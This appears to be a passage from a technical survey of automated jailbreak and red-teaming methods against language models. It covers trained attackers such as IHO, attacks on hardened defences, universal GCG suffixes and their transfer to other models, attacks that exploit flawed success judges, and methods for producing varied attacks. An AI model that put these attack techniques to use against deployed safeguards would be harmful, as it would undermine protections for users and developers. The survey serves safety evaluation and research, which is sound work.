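Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better prompt 20 times as likely and the worse one a twentieth as likely, the loss falls to 0.44 with IHO's β of 0.1. The loss already compares the attacker with its starting version, so there is no separate divergence penalty. This comparison doesn't fully protect variety, though. A high learning rate narrowed the vocabulary of the prompts at every β the researchers tried.

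### Results on undefended and hardened models

Limbach and colleagues trained one attacker per target on 60 requests and tested it on those requests and 40 others. Every attack had 512 attempts per request. The table compares IHO with GCG and with the best of the other attacks. The first three targets have only their ordinary safety training. The fourth has circuit breakers, and the last two have adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal signals.

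| ASR with 512 attempts | GCG, training requests | Best other, training requests | IHO, training requests | GCG, new requests | Best other, new requests | IHO, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 85% | 88% | 80% | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 92% | 87% | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 73% | 73% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% | 0% | 25% | 72% |
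| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% | 10% | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 45% | 53% |

On the undefended models, IHO is close to the best existing attack. Its advantage is much larger on the hardened models, where GCG almost never works. The attackers often did better on the new requests than on the training requests, so they had not simply memorised prompts. Limbach and colleagues attribute this partly to the new requests being easier. There were only 40 new requests, so some of the leads are small in absolute terms, and the eight-point lead in the last row is a difference of three requests.

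In most rows, the best attack other than IHO is Jailbreak-R1, a 2025 attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers used its published version without retraining it for each target, so some of IHO's lead may come from being trained against the target. IHO also did better than the other attacks tested on systems with a separate content filter.

A trained IHO attacker took 11 samples to reach an attack success rate of 30%, compared with 71 for Jailbreak-R1 and 252 for inpainting. These counts exclude the queries used in training. If a company blocks accounts that send many harmful requests, an outsider may not be able to train an attacker against its model. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, although they had a grant for red-teaming access. For similar reasons, they did not test Anthropic's models.

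### Transfer between targets

An outsider could instead train an attacker on an open model and then use it against the target. Limbach and colleagues found that this works well if the two models are about equally robust. An attacker trained on one hardened model often succeeded against another, so different defences seem to share some weaknesses. Attackers trained on weak models did badly against hardened ones. Training on hardened models also produced attackers that were less effective against weak models than attackers trained on weak models were.

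Training an attacker against its eventual target isn't always best. An attacker trained against Qwen 2.5 32B did slightly better at attacking GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model, than one trained against GLM-5.3-Flash itself. The researchers suspect that attacks succeeded more often against Qwen during training, which gave the attacker more rewards to learn from.

### Checks on the judge

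Limbach and colleagues had used StrongREJECT both to train the attacker and to measure its success, so they repeated the test on new requests with a second judge, HarmBench. On the two models with adversarial training, IHO still raised the ASR well above inpainting's, from 33% to 53% and from 28% to 53%. On the model with circuit breakers, the ASR rose only from 50% to 60%, compared with 25% to 72% under StrongREJECT. Much of IHO's most impressive result therefore depends on the choice of judge.

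One of the researchers also labelled samples of the replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or target had produced them. Correcting for the false positives found this way lowered the estimated success rates, especially on the model with circuit breakers, where inpainting's rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%. IHO's success rate was still clearly higher than inpainting's after the correction.

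Training can raise an attacker's average harm score while lowering its ASR. In a further experiment, the researchers applied IHO's training to an attacker that writes from left to right, using PAIR's instructions. The ASR rose on every target except the one with circuit breakers, where it fell even though the average harm score on the training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31. They suspect the attacker had learned to ask milder questions, which often drew slightly harmful replies but rarely ones that scored above 0.8.

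## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on a judge's verdicts on individual replies. A test with 512 attempts at each of 100 requests produces 51,200 replies, too many for people to read, so researchers leave most verdicts to a program or a language model. Two judges can disagree about whether the same attack succeeded.

### From refusal phrases to graded answers

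The simplest way to judge an attack is to check the reply for refusal phrases. Zou and colleagues (2023) did this with AdvBench, their set of 520 harmful requests written by a language model. They counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry". This rule takes almost no computation, and AdvBench gave later researchers a common set of requests. But *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the requests ask for the same information, and many researchers now use a subset of 50 without the near-duplicates.

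The rule also counts useless replies as successes, as long as they contain no refusal. An attack meant to get a pineapple cake recipe from the railway assistant would count as successful if the assistant replied "Pineapple cake is a kind of cake."

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the phrase list with a classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to identify replies that carry out the requested behaviour. It also standardised the requests and the steps for generating replies, so that researchers could compare attacks under the same conditions. According to *AMT-X* (2026), a later testing framework, the *HarmBench* comparison covered 18 attacks and 33 target models.

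*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested the judges. Three experts labelled 300 replies and agreed with each other about 95% of the time. The phrase list matched the experts' labels on only 56% of replies, and the HarmBench classifier on 78%. The benchmark uses Llama 3 70B as its judge because it performed about as well as GPT-4 and its weights are public. Researchers who submit an attack or defence may not use that judge in their own method, which reduces the risk of overfitting to it.

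StrongREJECT, the benchmark from Souly and colleagues, grades how useful a reply is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. A reply that isn't a refusal and is rated 4 for specificity (0.75) and 2 for convincingness (0.25) scores 0.5. A person can check the answers to the benchmark's 313 requests, which makes the replies easier to grade.

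Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase list scored replies 0.48 too high on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric scored them 0.01 too high. The phrase list also tended to rank the 17 jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the rubric. Part of the reason is that many jailbreaks make the target model less capable, so its answer is vague or incoherent even though it stops refusing.

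### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 AdvBench requests, which gives 150 cases per attack. They scored the replies with a phrase list, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The results for five of the attacks were:

| Share of cases counted as successes | Phrase list | Classifier | Rubric |
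|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase list and last under the rubric. When the researchers read the replies that the classifier's scorer had picked for one model, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The model had treated the prompt as a translation exercise, so it neither refused nor answered the request.

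The classifier was stricter than the rubric on stories and persuasion but much more lenient on translation, so no single adjustment would make the two agree. Because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for most replies, they can't say which judge was right about the other attacks.

### How often judges agree with people

Tests of judges against human labels have given very different results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 labelled replies, including refusals. JADES, which divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, compared with 90% for StrongREJECT and 88% for HarmBench.

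However, a judge can agree with people on most replies and still be wrong about many of those it marks as successes. Mu also used a set of 330 replies without refusals, of which people had labelled only 73 as successes. A judge that rejected every reply would agree with people 78% of the time. A judge using JailbreakBench's instructions reached 85.5% agreement, but its precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, was only 65%. Precision matters more than overall agreement for an ASR, because a single false success is enough to count a request as broken.

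In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges on harder cases. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, both as plain requests and using GCG, GCG with the REINFORCE objective, PAIR and Best-of-N. They kept only the replies that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5, because most other replies were refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. People then rated 6,642 replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

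The researchers balanced the labels so that half the replies for each attack and model were harmful, which left 2,746 replies. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on this set. Four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better on average. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%.

The errors depended on the combination of attack and target model. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The judge JailJudge gives a score instead of a yes or no, so the researchers could check whether a different threshold would help by measuring how often a randomly chosen harmful reply scored higher than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 64% on GCG replies and 48% on replies from the REINFORCE version,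 and moving the threshold can't fix a score that separates harmful from harmless replies this poorly.

Mu's results differ from those of Schwinn and colleagues at least partly because the judges were tested on different kinds of replies. Suppose an attack produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 doubtful replies, half of them harmful. A judge that recognises every refusal but guesses on the doubtful replies is right 95% of the time. Yet about half of its positive verdicts are wrong, and those verdicts determine the ASR. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the attacks it counts as successful really were. Schwinn and colleagues measured something close to the accuracy on the 100 doubtful replies, so their result doesn't mean that judges are useless on replies in general.

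### Attacks that exploit the judge

Making more attempts per request also raises the chance that the judge wrongly flags a harmless reply, which inflates the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a target model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its replies. If the errors are independent, one attempt per request gives an ASR of 0.5%, 50 attempts give 22%, and 512 attempts give 92%.

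Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this with Best-of-N, which benefits from false positives because it produces so many replies. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack.

Training an attacker on a judge's scores makes the problem worse, because the attacker learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. For example, a judge in the pineapple-cake test might count any reply that mentions flour as a success. If the assistant once replies "I can't help with flour or pineapple", the attacker gets a full reward and learns to list ingredients in its requests. Its score rises even though the assistant still hasn't given a recipe.

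Limbach and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in judges before choosing one to train their IHO attacker. Aegis counted empty replies as successes, while Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high harm scores to the toxic gibberish that a model with circuit breakers produces when its defence works. An attacker trained with Llama Guard could therefore have earned rewards for triggering the defence. The researchers chose StrongREJECT partly because its rubric gives low scores to empty and incoherent replies.

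Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether replies became more harmful as attacks progressed. Human ratings did not rise consistently, and judges did not become more accurate. This fits the earlier finding by Beyer and colleagues that attacks mainly reduce refusals. However, Schwinn and colleagues had already removed most refusals from their sample, so they could not have seen much of the increase in harmfulness that comes from fewer refusals.

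### Correcting for false successes

Researchers can estimate how many reported successes are real by having people label a sample of the positive verdicts. The share that people confirm is an estimate of the judge's precision, p. If a request has K positive verdicts and each is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.3, a request with one positive verdict has a 30% chance of a real success, and a request with five has an 83% chance. The corrected ASR is the average of these chances over all requests, counting requests with no positive verdict as zero.

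For example, suppose a judge reports success on six of ten requests, an ASR of 60%. Three of the six have one positive verdict each, one has two, and two have five each. With p at 0.3, the chance that the attack really succeeded is 30% for a request with one positive verdict, 51% with two, and 83% with five, so the corrected ASR across all ten requests is about 31%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several positive verdicts per request instead of stopping at the first one.

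The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent and that its precision is the same for every request. Both assumptions can fail if the judge consistently misreads replies to certain requests. In an extreme case, all its positive verdicts are correct on 30% of requests and all are wrong on the other 70%. Its precision is still 0.3 if every request has the same number of positive verdicts, but five positive verdicts on one request give a 30% chance that at least one is correct, instead of 83%. Near-identical replies cause the same problem, since the judge will probably make the same mistake on all of them.

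Estimating p from a small sample causes a smaller error in the other direction. Suppose the true precision is 0.3, but the estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. With five positive verdicts, the formula gives 67% or 92%, which averages 80% instead of the correct 83%. Limbach and colleagues point out that their corrected rates are therefore somewhat low on average, though they are not a guaranteed minimum because errors can be correlated. The correction also ignores harmful replies that the judge missed.

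When there are few positive verdicts, people can check them all instead of using the formula. Inpainting attacks on circuit breakers produced only 65 such verdicts, and checking them showed that the judge had overstated the attack success rate by 213%.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Equally good attacks may have different ASRs if one is given more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B unaltered requests, 50 times each, with a high temperature setting that makes replies more varied, and the ASR was 83%. A published comparison had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. Repeating the requests came close to the best jailbreak, although the judges in the two studies were not identical.

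The target model's settings can change the ASR over repeated attempts even if they don't change the single-attempt ASR. Suppose one setting makes 20% of requests succeed every time and the rest never, while another gives every request a 20% chance per attempt. With one attempt per request, the ASR is 20% in both cases. With 49 attempts, it is still 20% for the first setting but almost 100% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Llama 2, where the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the ASR with 49 attempts rose with temperature.

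Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing their search budgets. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request led DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies and DeepInception could collect only one. When both could collect five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. It also went from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

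The threshold for success can have just as large an effect. Limbach and colleagues give the example of a request with four replies. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack fails if all four score 0.49, but succeeds if one scores 0.51 and the others zero. In their tests with 512 attempts, Best-of-N had an ASR of 45% on Qwen 2.5 32B at a threshold of 0.8 and 100% at 0.5. At the lower threshold, IHO reached at least 97% on every target, so the test could no longer show which defence was strongest.

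They also developed a measure that averages success over all thresholds and all numbers of attempts up to the maximum. It gives 0.49 for the first set of four replies and 0.32 for the second. The measure still depends on the judge.

Different judges can give very different success rates for the same replies. *Escaping Alignment* used two judges to score the same 12 million replies from a small Qwen model. Granite Guardian labelled 4.4% of them unsafe, and HarmBench's classifier labelled 0.3%. If every request had the same chance of success, 100 attempts per request would give an ASR of 99% under the first judge and 26% under the second.

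Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If α is the true success rate of a single attempt, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 76% of harmful replies from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, the ASR is 46%. With 90% and 30% for the second system, it is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues had met this problem in practice, when their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

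A reader can interpret an ASR only if the researchers report:

- what counts as a success, including any threshold;
- which requests they used, and whether answering them would really be harmful;
- how many replies they collected per request, including those used during the search, and how they chose which ones to judge;
- the target model's version, system prompt, temperature and maximum reply length;
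- the judge's version, its error rates for each attack and target, and whether it also guided the attack;
- the ASR of the unaltered requests with the same number of attempts.

Benchmark requests need checking because some are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a benchmark listed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. One clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

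### Ways to make verdicts more reliable

A second judge that played no part in the attack can reveal whether the attacker has learned the first judge's mistakes, but not mistakes that both judges make. Schwinn and colleagues found that when three of their four judges got a reply wrong, the fourth usually did too, with an accuracy as low as 17% for one judge. Unanimous agreement was therefore weak evidence that a verdict was correct.

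Having people label the replies judged successful addresses the problem more directly, and it is practical because failed attempts usually far outnumber successes. But people also need a clear definition of success. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, whereas StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people labelled the same 40 replies. Their reliability score was 0.88 for whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 for whether it legitimised harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled harm. The remaining replies in the set of 859 were then labelled by one person each.

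Stricter thresholds remove some false successes, but also some real, partial ones. Limbach and colleagues raised their threshold to 0.8 to filter out false successes, but most of the requests on which inpainting appeared to succeed against circuit breakers were still false successes. A higher threshold helps only if the judge gives real successes higher scores than false ones.

Researchers can also choose requests that are easier to judge. Schwinn and colleagues raised average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 of their 100 requests on which judges were most accurate. This narrows what the test covers, since subtle harms such as propaganda may be the hardest to judge and the first to be removed.

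For some goals, a program can check success without any judgement. HarmBench checks for copyrighted text by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from passages of text. A prompt injection test can check whether an agent sent an email or printed a chosen word. OpenAI used such automatic checks to reward GPT-Red. These checks work only when a program can recognise the outcome, and even an exact check can measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels a reply unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

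## What attacks cost and which failures they find

Two attacks with the same attack success rate (ASR) can have very different costs. They can also find different numbers of separate weaknesses, because a hundred successes may all be variations on one trick. A developer with a limited budget needs to know both before choosing an attack.

### Four kinds of cost

Target queries are the prompts an attacker sends to the target model. They are often the tightest limit on an outsider, who pays for every reply and may lose their account after too many harmful requests. A company testing its own model can send as many as its hardware allows.

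An attack's computation includes everything it has to run, such as gradient calculations, an attacker model and a judge. The target may account for only a small part of it. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the US bank Capital One in which 10,000 attempts on Mistral 7B took 10 to 12 hours on seven graphics cards. Four cards ran the attacker model, and the target, the judge and the program that selected attacks used one each.

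Engineering time is the time spent designing and tuning the attack. A handwritten template needs almost no computation, but an expert may spend days writing it. Trained attackers also take engineering time. The OpenAI paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that results varied considerably between training runs and depended on how the reward was shaped. A team may therefore have to train several attackers to get a good one.

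One-off training is the computation spent before the first attack. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) timed several ways of training an attacker against Llama 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning took more than five days, while the paper's own method took less than two.

### When a trained attacker pays for itself

Suppose an attacker costs 10,000 units to train and 10 units per request, while a search costs 500 units per request and needs no training. The trained attacker saves 490 units per request, so the savings cover its training cost after 10,000/490, or about 20.4, requests. At 20 requests, the search still costs less in total, at 10,000 units against 10,200 for the trained attacker. At 21 requests, the trained attacker costs less, at 10,210 units against 10,500, and at 100 requests it costs 11,000 against 50,000.

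This calculation assumes that both methods succeed equally often. If the trained attacker succeeds on only 60 of the 100 requests, the tester can run the search on the other 40, for a total of 31,000 units. That is still much less than the total for searching on all 100.

The calculation also assumes that the target stays the same. If the developer releases a new version after every 15 requests, and each version needs a newly trained attacker, the search always uses fewer units per version (7,500 against 10,150). Lee and colleagues found a way to reuse most of the training. They stored the prompts their attacker generated during training, scored them again on the new target, and trained a fresh attacker on the best ones. In their original run, training on the selected prompts took about two hours, compared with almost 42 hours for the stage that produced the prompts.

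### One suffix for many requests

A universal attack uses one string on many requests, which spreads the compute spent finding it across them. To find a universal suffix with the gradient method GCG, Zou and colleagues added up the token-forcing losses for 25 requests and looked for token swaps that lowered the total. They started with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25.

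A full run of the universal suffix search tests each of its 256,000 candidates on up to 25 requests, for at most 6.4 million evaluations. 25 separate searches would take the same number, so the universal suffix takes fewer evaluations in total from the 26th request on, because each new request needs only one query.

One suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2 when tested on 100 requests that the search had not used. Separate searches for individual requests had succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama 2, although each used much less computation than the universal search.

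### When suffixes transfer to other models

A suffix that transfers can be reused, so the compute spent finding it can serve attacks on several models. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes against the summed losses of two to four open models, then tried them on commercial ones. A single suffix succeeded on 47% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5 and 29% to GPT-4. The highest figures in the paper's table, 87% and 47%, count an attack as successful if any one of several suffixes worked. The paper's text gives these figures as 88% and 54%.

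Other researchers soon got weaker results with GCG. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a run took about 12 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, and that suffixes optimised on Vicuna did much worse on other models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran the most thorough test, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the suffix search three times on each of the same combinations of open models and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. For each model, they subtracted the success rate of the requests without a suffix, to measure only what the suffix added. They used the same 25 requests for the search and the test, which should have made success easier.

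The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B, but on average made attacks no more successful on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Developers trained these three models for safety with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones. Models trained only to imitate examples of good behaviour were much easier to attack, though one of them, OpenChat, also resisted the transferred suffixes.

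Optimising directly on the more resistant models didn't help much. Suffixes optimised on the smaller Llama 2 model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Even suffixes optimised on the larger model raised the attack success rate against it by only four percentage points.

These results are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues, who showed that some suffixes transfer to some models. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they used a stricter judge than a list of refusal phrases. The later tests showed that a tester can't count on transfer. The final version of Meade and colleagues' paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title and describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

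Suffixes from a preference-trained model sometimes transfer well. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), ordinary GCG suffixes optimised on Llama 2 succeeded on an average of 52.5% of requests across seven other models, but only 5.8% on Gemma 7B. The prompts in these tests also told the model how to begin its reply, which may account for some of the successes.

Attacks other than suffixes can also transfer between models. When Zymet and colleagues trained their selection program on Mistral 7B, the attacks it chose succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3 70B, compared with 9% for random selection and 45% for a program trained on Llama 3 itself. The attackers trained with Indirect Harmfulness Optimization also transferred, mainly between similarly robust models.

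A tester can therefore try transferred attacks first and run the compute-heavy search only on requests where they fail. But the failure of a transferred attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. The transferred suffixes failed against Llama 2, yet Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke it on every request by using a search adapted to that model.

### One way in or ten

Suppose two attackers each make 100 attempts to get the railway assistant to mention pineapple. One succeeds 90 times, always by asking about the buffet car. The other succeeds 40 times, four times with each of ten different approaches.

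A worst-case test needs only one success, and the 90% attacker usually finds one sooner. If attempts are independent, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, compared with 92% for the other attacker. But it relies on a single weakness, and it never succeeds if the developer has already trained the assistant to deflect questions about the buffet car. The other attacker still succeeds in 36% of attempts against that defence, which gives it an 89% chance of at least one success in five, so it is the safer choice when the tester doesn't know what the defence covers.

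The 40% attacker is also better for surveying failures, because it finds ten problems instead of one. It is better for building a training set too, because ninety examples about the buffet car may teach the assistant to be careful about buffet cars and little else. The developer can make up for the 40% attacker's lower success rate by running it about twice as long.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often leads to mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows to one or a few kinds of attack. An attacker that Lee and colleagues trained this way against Gemma 2B wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma 2B and 91% on a Mistral model, but never on nine other models. Their more varied attacker succeeded 85% of the time on Gemma 2B and between 23% and 77% on the other ten models. The collapsed attacker therefore had the higher ASR on Gemma 2B, although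 the varied one would be more useful for most purposes.

### Rewards for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty as well as success. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* added a bonus for prompts that share few words with earlier prompts and have different embeddings from them. An embedding here is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

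For example, a near-copy of the buffet-car question might score 1 for success and 0.1 for novelty, while a question about the fruit stall scores 0.8 for success and 0.7 for novelty. If novelty counts for half as much as success, the totals are 1.05 and 1.15, so the attacker scores higher by asking something different.

The weight on novelty is hard to set. If it is too low, the attacker still repeats itself, and if it is too high, the attacker writes unusual prompts that don't work. When Lee and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 2B and Llama 2, it found no successful attacks. In tests by Beutel and colleagues on GPT-4 Turbo, it had an average success rate of 69%, but results varied widely between training runs. Both groups were comparing it with their own methods, so they may have tuned it less carefully.

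### An archive of attack types

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, keeps an archive of prompts sorted by type, for example in a grid with a row for each subject and a column for each tactic. A language model rewrites a prompt from the archive, and the method compares the new version only with the prompt already in the cell for that version's subject and tactic. A mediocre role-play attack can therefore stay in the archive even if every attack in another column is stronger.

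With five subjects and eight tactics, the grid has 40 cells, and testers can target the empty ones next. But people have to choose the rows and columns, as Beutel and colleagues point out. Nothing directs the search toward types of attack that don't fit the grid.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues instead trained the attacker with a generative flow network (GFlowNet) objective, which teaches it to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If the buffet-car question has a reward of 3 and the fruit-stall question a reward of 1, the attacker should ask the buffet-car question three times as often.

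Training minimises

loss = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, R(x) is the reward, and Z is a learned number that should approach the sum of all rewards, here 4. Suppose the attacker asks about the buffet car 90% of the time. The loss is (log 1.2)² = 0.03 for that question and (log 0.4)² = 0.84 for the fruit stall, so the neglected question has the larger effect on training. Both losses reach zero only at 75% and 25%.

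The actual GFlowNet reward combines the judge's score with the prompt's probability under the untrained attacker, which favours natural language. The divergence penalty in reinforcement learning is meant to achieve a similar balance, but in practice training often collapses before reaching it. The GFlowNet loss can also use stored prompts that the current attacker would rarely write, so the attacker is less likely to forget attacks it found earlier.

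The GFlowNet attacker works less well against safety-trained targets, where few prompts earn any reward. On Gemma 2B, it succeeded only 12% of the time. Lee and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the original attacker to imitate every stored prompt that had scored above a threshold, giving each equal weight. This raised the success rate to 85%.

### Goals written by another model

Beutel and colleagues separated the choice of goal from the attack. They had a language model write a long list of goals, each with a yes/no question for the judge, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise. They then used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to achieve whichever goal it was given. NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker later used a similar division. With this approach, the goals vary regardless of the attacker, but the attacker may still use the same trick for every goal.

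To prevent this, Beutel and colleagues had the attacker write a series of attacks with the same goal and rewarded it for making each one different from all the earlier ones. They isolated differences in style by removing the part of each attack's embedding that reflects the goal. Suppose embeddings have one component for the goal and one for style, and two attacks have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, is 0.8 because they share a goal. Without the goal component it is −1, so the attacker earns the full reward for changing its style.

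The total reward multiplies the scores for success, style, closeness to an example of the goal, and length. Scores of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for style multiply to 0.09, whereas their average is 0.5. The attacker therefore can't make up for repeating itself by succeeding more often.

They compared the attackers on 654 goals with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Diversity is the average cosine distance between attacks, which is 1 minus their similarity:

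| How the attacker learned | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reward for success and novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, series of attacks | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, series with style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

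Giving attackers separate goals produced a much better balance than rewarding success alone. However, the success rates come from a general classifier of unsafe content, and the attackers often ignored their specific goals. Judged by the yes/no questions, the single-attack version achieved its goal only 15% of the time, and the versions that wrote a series achieved theirs only 3%. Part of the reward came from the general classifier, which was easier to satisfy than the specific goals.

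This problem didn't arise in the researchers' tests of indirect prompt injection, where the yes/no question was the only measure of success. The versions with separate goals succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and their attacks were almost as diverse.

### Closing off what the attacker has found

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, changed the target during the search. Their method repeats three steps:

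1. An attacker trains against the target and stores its successful prompts.
2. The target learns to refuse those prompts, so they no longer earn a reward.
3. A fresh attacker starts against the retrained target and has to find something else.

After five rounds, a final attacker learns from the prompts of all rounds. Easy weaknesses tend to disappear early, which pushes later attackers towards harder ones. Retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a run of 22 and a half hours.

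Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with the plain GFlowNet method, giving both the same number of scored attempts. They trained one copy of the target to refuse the GFlowNet attacks and another to refuse the Active Attacks prompts, then tested each copy on the other method's attacks. The Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time on the copy trained against GFlowNet, while the GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time on the copy trained against Active Attacks.

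The paper divides one rate by the other and reports a gain of more than 400 times. This ratio is misleading because the two rates come from different models, and it would be infinite if the smaller rate were zero. The 31% is more informative because it shows that the GFlowNet attacker had missed many weaknesses that another attacker could find. The attackers targeted only small models, with at most seven billion parameters, though the prompts they found on the smallest one also helped train models of up to 70 billion parameters to refuse.

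Later rounds find weaknesses in the retrained model, and retraining may have caused some of them. A tester who wants to survey the original model's weaknesses should also try the prompts on that model.

### Choosing from a library of known attacks

Attackers that learn from scratch may never try techniques that people have already documented. The earlier WildTeaming method randomly combines entries from a library of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics, and an attacker model turns each combination into a prompt. Choosing one request and two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible combinations. Zymet and colleagues' Adaptive Instruction Composition uses the same library but learns which combinations to try.

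For each attempt, a small neural network predicts the chance of success for each of 500 random combinations, along with how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centered on the predicted chance, with the uncertainty as its spread, and tries the combination with the highest score. Suppose one combination has a predicted chance of 0.5 with a spread of 0.05, and another has 0.3 with a spread of 0.2. The second gets the higher score about one time in six, so the program still tests it occasionally. A single setting controls how much the program explores. The program never reuses a successful combination, but it can try the same request with a different tactic.

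The researchers made 10,000 attempts on each target with random selection and with two versions of the program, one that favoured exploration and one that favoured known successes. The results for Llama 3 70B show the difference most clearly:

| Selection | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| Exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
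| Exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

The exploiting version had five times as many successes as random selection, but only 22% more requests that succeeded at least once. It used each of these requests about four times. The exploring version succeeded much less often but covered the most requests, so it would be better for a survey. All three took about the same time to run, so the exploiting version took far less time per success than the others.

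Adding tactics to each combination reduced this conflict. With three tactics instead of one, the exploiting version succeeded 3,711 times on Llama 3.3 70B and covered 2,725 different requests, while random selection succeeded 1,771 times and covered 1,709 requests.

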